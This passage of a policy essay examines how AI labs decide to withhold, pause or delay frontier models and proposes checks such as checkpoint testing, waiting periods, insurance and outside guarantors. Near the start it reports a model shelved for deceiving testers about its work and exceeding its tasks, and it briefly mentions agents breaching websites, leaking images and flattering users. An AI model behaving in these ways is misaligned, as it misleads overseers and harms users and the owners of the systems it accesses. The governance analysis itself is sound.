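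OpenAI's next decision, by contrast, was to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), and people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In testing, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It did not always tell people what it had or hadn't done, and it went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

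Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from giving up too easily when it meets an obstacle. Kobie quotes her as calling the tendency to give up "laziness". This suggests that the problem came partly from training, and that OpenAI could try again from an earlier checkpoint.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best counterexample to the claim that a lab will release a finished model whatever the tests find. OpenAI had trained it and planned a launch, then cancelled the launch because of the test results. But OpenAI still had other new models to sell. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and OpenAI had launched two other GPT-6 models the week before. If GPT-6.1 Astra used the same pretraining as GPT-6 Astra, which seems likely, OpenAI gave up only the later part of the work, which was probably cheaper.

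OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to fear the consequences of a release. Kobie lists recent incidents in which its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. After a month of such incidents, the company could expect to be blamed more for any harm if it knowingly released a more deceptive model. We can't infer that it would have cancelled the same model without them.

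### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage. The pause will end when the filters meet that standard, but Amodei gave no date.

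He also said that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring. It is unclear whether this was one of the models in the release pause. If it was, the lab gave up some of the model's help with its own research as well as sales, which is more than it would have given up in an ordinary launch delay.

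News reports confused both decisions with the postponed pretraining of Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) makes clear that the six-week minimum in CyberScoop's headline applies to that training. A lab that postpones pretraining hasn't yet paid for the model, so the relevant test here is the release pause, which applies to models that already exist.

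Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not see the pause as very bad news. But Amodei announced several things in the same essay, and the market may also have been reacting to other news, so one morning's share price is weak evidence that the pause cost Anthropic little.

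### Releases that went ahead

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days. It published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, only about three weeks after launch, and critics complained that the card contained very little about dangerous capabilities. Google said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. It published a fuller technical report in June. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking a commitment to openness it had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

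The late report shows that Google was willing to let the public use the model before outsiders could read about the tests, not that the tests were incomplete. That distinction was little help to anyone deciding in April whether to rely on the model.

Other companies did much the same. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

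There is better evidence that OpenAI overrode a test when it updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, its other results looked good, and users in a trial liked the new version, so it went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days later and afterwards said that launching it had been the wrong call. OpenAI seems to have given more weight to the test results and the user trial than to its testers' concerns. Sunk cost is an unlikely explanation, because the update must have cost little compared with training GPT-4o.

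In mid-February 2025, days before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team told Amodei that without the right safeguards the model could help someone create bioweapons. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Anthropic was hurrying to keep pace with competitors at the time. The company concluded that the stricter of the two security standards it was considering wasn't yet necessary, and released the model under the lighter one on 24 February. That conclusion may well have been correct, but the company had to reach it with the launch only days away. It adopted the stricter standard for Claude Opus 4 in May.

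OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore each gone ahead with some releases and delayed others. In several of the delays, the lab had something else to sell.

### Models nobody hears about

The table lists only cases that became public, and there are probably many others. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two labs. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold, and were struggling to make them safe enough for the public. They also said staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

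Some of these models are already doing valuable work. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. But unreleased models also carried out the Hugging Face break-in, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

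Some of these models may be a few weeks from launch, so they can't all be counted as withheld. An outsider can't distinguish a model that a lab has decided never to release from one it hasn't finished testing. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, which is a prediction about models whose release was still undecided.

The public cases are also a biased sample. A lab has good reason to announce that it is withholding a model because it is too powerful, since this makes the lab look responsible and far ahead. People accused OpenAI of seeking publicity this way with GPT-2. A lab gets no such credit for withholding a disappointing model, and we know about Behemoth mainly because Meta had announced it early and people at the company talked to reporters. The share of models withheld for safety is therefore probably smaller among all withheld models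 than in the table, and the share withheld for weak performance is probably larger.

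## Putting the decision to stop before the money is spent

Film financiers do most of their checking before the first day of shooting, because after that they usually have to keep paying no matter what they learn. A lab could do the same before a training run. People who didn't propose the run would check the forecast of the model's abilities, the security of the computers that will hold it, the plan for testing it, and the results that would make the lab stop.

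Film producers set aside a contingency for overruns, a practice that would carry over particularly well to AI labs. A lab could similarly protect its testing time by scheduling the launch a fixed number of weeks after training ends instead of on a calendar date. If training overran by ten days, the launch would move back ten days and the testers would lose no time.

An early check wouldn't save much money, though, because a lab commits to buying most of its computing long before any particular run. Suppose the $140 million run has a 5% chance of producing a model the lab will refuse to release. If a check before training catches one in five of those models, it saves $1.4 million on average. The better reasons to check early are that nobody can steal or misuse a model that doesn't exist, and that people seem to find it easier to stop a project before it is nearly finished.

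### Anthropic's postponed run

Anthropic planned to start pretraining its next model in November 2026 but has put this off until January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company had decided its next generation of models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security" than the company had at the time. It wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment (getting it to behave as its makers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He also said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

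It is hard to tell what this cost the company. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the launch also slipped by six weeks and a competitor's next model still arrived on the same date, the hypothetical model that earns $192 million a week would earn about $1.15 billion less, eight times the cost of the run.

But one commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on post-training anyway, in which case it gave up very little. Another commenter thinks somebody inside the company would expose a sham. A third points out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, so Anthropic may not have fallen behind. Outsiders would need to see the company's training schedule to settle the question.

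The delay probably doesn't slow AI progress much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is presumably low because only pretraining is delayed, while research on better methods continues. If better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds every year, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 13% more out of the same chips, which makes up for some of the lost time.

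But slowing progress wasn't the main purpose. If the company does six weeks of security work before a stronger model exists, that could help a lot even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise.

Amodei also wants a law requiring every frontier lab to assess the risks each time it starts training a new model or using one internally. In another passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes letting the government block training, internal use or release if the danger to the public is unacceptable. Lifland supports both ideas. The blocking power would make the assessment resemble a film's closing, because without it a lab could record that a run was dangerous and start it anyway.

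### Judging a model that doesn't exist yet

The obvious objection to checking before a run is that there is no model to test. A lab can use smaller models to forecast a large one's general ability, but it learns much less about how the large one will behave after post-training. OpenAI presumably couldn't have known before the run that GPT-6.1 Astra would deceive people more than its predecessor did, so the run would probably have passed a check.

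Film guarantors can also judge a film before it exists, because they promise only that it will be delivered on time and on budget, not that it will be good. A check before training can likewise focus on what the lab already has, such as its security, its monitoring and the number of testers it employs. Some of Anthropic's reasons for waiting concerned preparations like these.

Testers can check the rest at checkpoints. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a rule for this. The lab would send an auditor a hash, or short fingerprint, of each checkpoint's exact weights. It could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and eventually as many as 90. Training could continue in the meantime. annawang considered making the next stage of training wait too, but thought labs would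 respond by giving testers fewer checkpoints to examine.

In 2025, a former employee complained that OpenAI was testing checkpoints instead of the models it released. The fingerprints would also help with this problem. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so an auditor could confirm whether the lab had tested the same model it later used.

A check partway through a run can save more money than one at the start, because testers learn more from a half-trained model than from a plan. If a check halfway through the $140 million run caught half of the models that the lab would refuse to release, it would save $1.75 million on average, even though half the money would already have been spent.

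Checkpoints don't remove the need to test the finished model. Some problems are hard to find in a short test, annawang notes, such as those that appear when many copies of a model work together or when one copy works on a long task.

### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

Amodei's proposed *waiting period* would begin when a significantly stronger model finished training. For the first 60 to 90 days, the lab couldn't use it to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day version. Its promise, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". During those 14 days, Anthropic's staff could still use the model for other work, and the company could release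 it.

Lifland and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, have published estimates of how far such waits would push back future AI systems:

| Length of wait | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
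| 60 days (60–90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

These estimates aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might speed up. The estimates seem to differ mainly because they measure the delay to different milestones, of which superintelligence would presumably come last. Lifland's figures are also medians from very wide ranges, so a difference of a week or two means little.

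The delay grows because the lab has to wait again with every new model. Suppose each model takes 120 units of research to develop. A lab does 1 unit a day with the help of model 0, 2 with model 1, 4 with model 2 and 8 with model 3. It has been using model 0 and has just finished training model 1. The later models would then be ready on these days:

| Length of wait | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
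|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 105 |
| 14 days | Day 67 | Day 104 | Day 126 |
| 60 days | Day 90 | Day 150 | Day 180 |

With a 14-day wait, the lab works at half speed for 14 days after finishing each model because it has to use the previous one. It loses 7 days each time, so model 2 is 7 days late and model 4 is 21 days late. A 60-day wait is more than four times as long but makes model 4 75 days late, which is less than four times the delay. The published estimates follow the same pattern, with Gould and Bostock's 14-day wait delaying superintelligence by about 2.6 days per day of waiting and the 60-day wait by 2.1.

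The effect could be smaller in practice. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and calls these assumptions generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a lab might improve its research model in steps too small to count. annawang would prevent this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait.

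Opinions differ on whether even the full effect would be enough. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had earlier written that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, while a 60-day wait adds about four months. Häggström calls the 14-day version inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude once AI is improving itself. Six 14-day waits would total twelve weeks. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. For testing, though, 60 days would be a large improvement on the ten business days METR had with Mythos 5.1.

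Another way to slow research is to limit the share of its computing that a lab can spend on improving capabilities. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate this as about as good as a wait or slightly better, and would ideally use both, since a limit on computing slows research immediately and a wait has more effect later. (elifland is the name Lifland uses on LessWrong.)

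#### A wait that would require release

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes changing the waiting period so that a lab could use a model to build its successor only after the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Patel argues that this would help labs and everyone else improve alignment as they went along. It would also stop labs from building each model with an even stronger one that nobody outside the lab had seen.

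However, Patel's rule would give labs a new reason to release models they should hold back. Suppose a lab can gain $2 billion from using a model in its own research and $1 billion from selling it, but selling it would expose the lab to $1.5 billion of expected damages. At present the lab would keep the model in-house, because that gains it $2 billion, while releasing the model as well would reduce the total to $1.5 billion. Under the rule, keeping the model in-house would gain the lab almost nothing, so it would release the model. The rule would be much safer if somebody independent also had to approve the release.

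### Dropping the promise to pause

A lab can also announce in advance what would make it stop. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. Version 3.0 removed this requirement in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and plans to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

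Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish.

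Anthropic also thought it might be unable to meet some of the later requirements alone. It cited RAND, a research institute, which had said that security good enough to stop the most capable government hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped governments would step in as the dangers became clear, but found that they had moved slowly.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. The company admits that this hasn't happened yet.

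Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a member of Anthropic's staff replied that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means outsiders could never rely on the promise very much.

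*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, blames the pressure to grow. It traces how Anthropic weakened the policy in stages while its valuation rose from about $4 billion in 2023 to $380 billion in the month it dropped the pause. SaferAI, which grades labs' risk management, had already lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in 2024 and to 1.7 in 2025. The argument is plausible, but the valuation rose so steadily that any change to the policy would have coincided with a higher valuation. The essay also reports that GovAI largely accepted Anthropic's reasoning about competitors and found that the company hadn't lowered any existing safeguards.

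Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Nine months after the policy change, Anthropic postponed a training run for six weeks, though no rule required it to. A company can evidently slow down alone for that long when it wants to. The old promise mattered because it was supposed to apply even if the company would rather have kept going.

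The new policy also includes commitments that apply only if Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This is a little like the mutual funding agreement on a film, except that film financiers sign one contract and can sue each other under it. Anthropic's competitors have signed no such contract with Anthropic, so each lab can wait for the others to go first.

A more modest promise, like the planned pauses in Doerflinger's experiments, might be easier to keep. A lab could promise to pause a run for three days at its halfway point and ask people who hadn't approved the run whether to continue. The lab would only need to know when the run was half finished, not exactly how much biology a model must learn to become dangerous.

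### What the law requires at each stage

| Rule | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A duty to notify the European Commission once the company knows a model will pass a computing threshold | Probably, though lawyers can argue about models that never go on sale | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act | Yes, for companies that sign it | Yes | Yes |
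| California's SB 53 | No separate duty | Yes | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | No separate duty | Yes | Yes |
| US executive order, June 2026 | No | No | No, but companies can volunteer to give the government early access |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty |

None of these rules requires a lab to get permission before starting a run. Companies that sign the European code agree to continue developing a model only if the risks are acceptable, but they make that judgement themselves.

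The June order set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the order as ruling out "mandatory governmental licensing, pre-clearance, or permitting". The government still used export-control law to force two of Anthropic's models offline that same month.

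Under the accord, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Auditors might become something like a film's guarantor if they could watch a run in progress and stop it. But a lab that hires its own auditor can presumably replace it, which film producers generally can't do to a guarantor halfway through a shoot.

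### A guarantor for safety

A safety guarantor would watch a training run much as a completion guarantor watches a shoot, and could halt it.

Access is probably the easiest part to copy. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with *embedded evaluators*, independent people who have roughly the same access as employees. He wants the law to require every frontier lab to admit them. Anthropic's policy states that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

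A film guarantor sometimes has to finish the film itself. A safety guarantor wouldn't have to finish the model, so its job would be simpler in that respect. But it would need nearly the opposite incentive, because a film guarantor loses money if nobody delivers the film, whereas a safety guarantor should lose money if the model does harm. If it were paid the same whether or not the lab released the model, it would do best to halt every project. If it were paid only on release, and the lab could choose a different guarantor next time, it would be tempted to approve too much.

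#### Insurance

Insurance is one way to balance these incentives. In the earlier invented example, two more weeks of testing reduced the chance of a $20 billion harm from 3% to 1% and cost the lab $385 million in sales. An insurer covering the whole harm would have to charge at least $600 million before the extra tests and $200 million after them. Waiting would save the lab $400 million on its premium, more than it would lose in sales, so it would wait even if it cared only about money. But if the insurance covered only the first $1 billion, the tests would reduce the premium by just $20 million, and the lab would release the model at once.

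The insurer would also have to know that the risk was 3% and not 0.3%. Film guarantors have plenty of past films to go on, but an insurer of AI catastrophes would have almost no losses to learn from. If each of *n* models has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of seeing no catastrophe in *n* releases falls below 5% once *p*, the risk per release, is more than about 3/*n*. A hundred releases without a catastrophe are consistent with a risk of up to 3% each, so the fair price for covering a $20 billion harm could be from almost nothing to $600 million. To rule out a risk above 0.1% with the same confidence, the insurer would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe. Even then, the next model might be more dangerous than any of the earlier ones.

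Insurers can cover a risk that has caused few disasters if they understand the technology well. American nuclear operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sets premiums partly by inspecting how well each plant runs. The operators share the losses, so each has a stake in how careful the others are. Trout's proposal for compulsory AI insurance also favours a specialised insurer or one that the labs own together, and would bar a lab from insuring itself through a subsidiary. But a reactor can run for decades, while a leading model may have a successor in twelve weeks. The labs might also not want their work inspected by an insurer that their competitors partly own.

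Compulsory insurance also needs clear liability, since an insurer will reduce a lab's risks only if it expects to pay for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that new safety laws should not weaken companies' existing liability for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. It certainly isn't enough for the worst disasters, because no lab or insurer could pay for the damage.

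#### Approval by a regulator

Under *approval regulation*, a company can't sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe. The United States regulates new medicines this way. In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) proposes two such approvals for the largest AI projects, one before training and one before deployment.

A regulator doesn't have to put a price on a catastrophe, and it can refuse permission when the evidence is poor, so the lack of past losses matters less. It also has roughly the incentive to refuse that a film guarantor lacks, because people blame a drug regulator for approving a harmful medicine but seldom notice a good one that it delayed. The resulting caution is a serious drawback for ordinary products but more reasonable for a product that might cause a catastrophe.

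Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that approval would work as well for AI, partly because the product is hard to define and nobody knows all the harms to test for. Anthropic's experience with biology supports them, since even Anthropic couldn't decide whether its models had crossed its own thresholds. Lifland accepts that disputed judgements are unavoidable for now, but would rather the government made them than the companies.

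An independent party's mistakes would cost much less during training than afterwards. If an evaluator wrongly halted a run on 25,000 chips for a week, the lab would waste at most about $8.4 million of computing time, at $2 per chip-hour. A week's delay to the invented model's launch would lose $192 million in sales, so the lab would fight it much harder. An embedded evaluator could therefore be allowed to stop a run for a few days without proving it dangerous, as long as a public body then had to confirm or lift the halt. The lab shouldn't be able to dismiss an evaluator for using that power.
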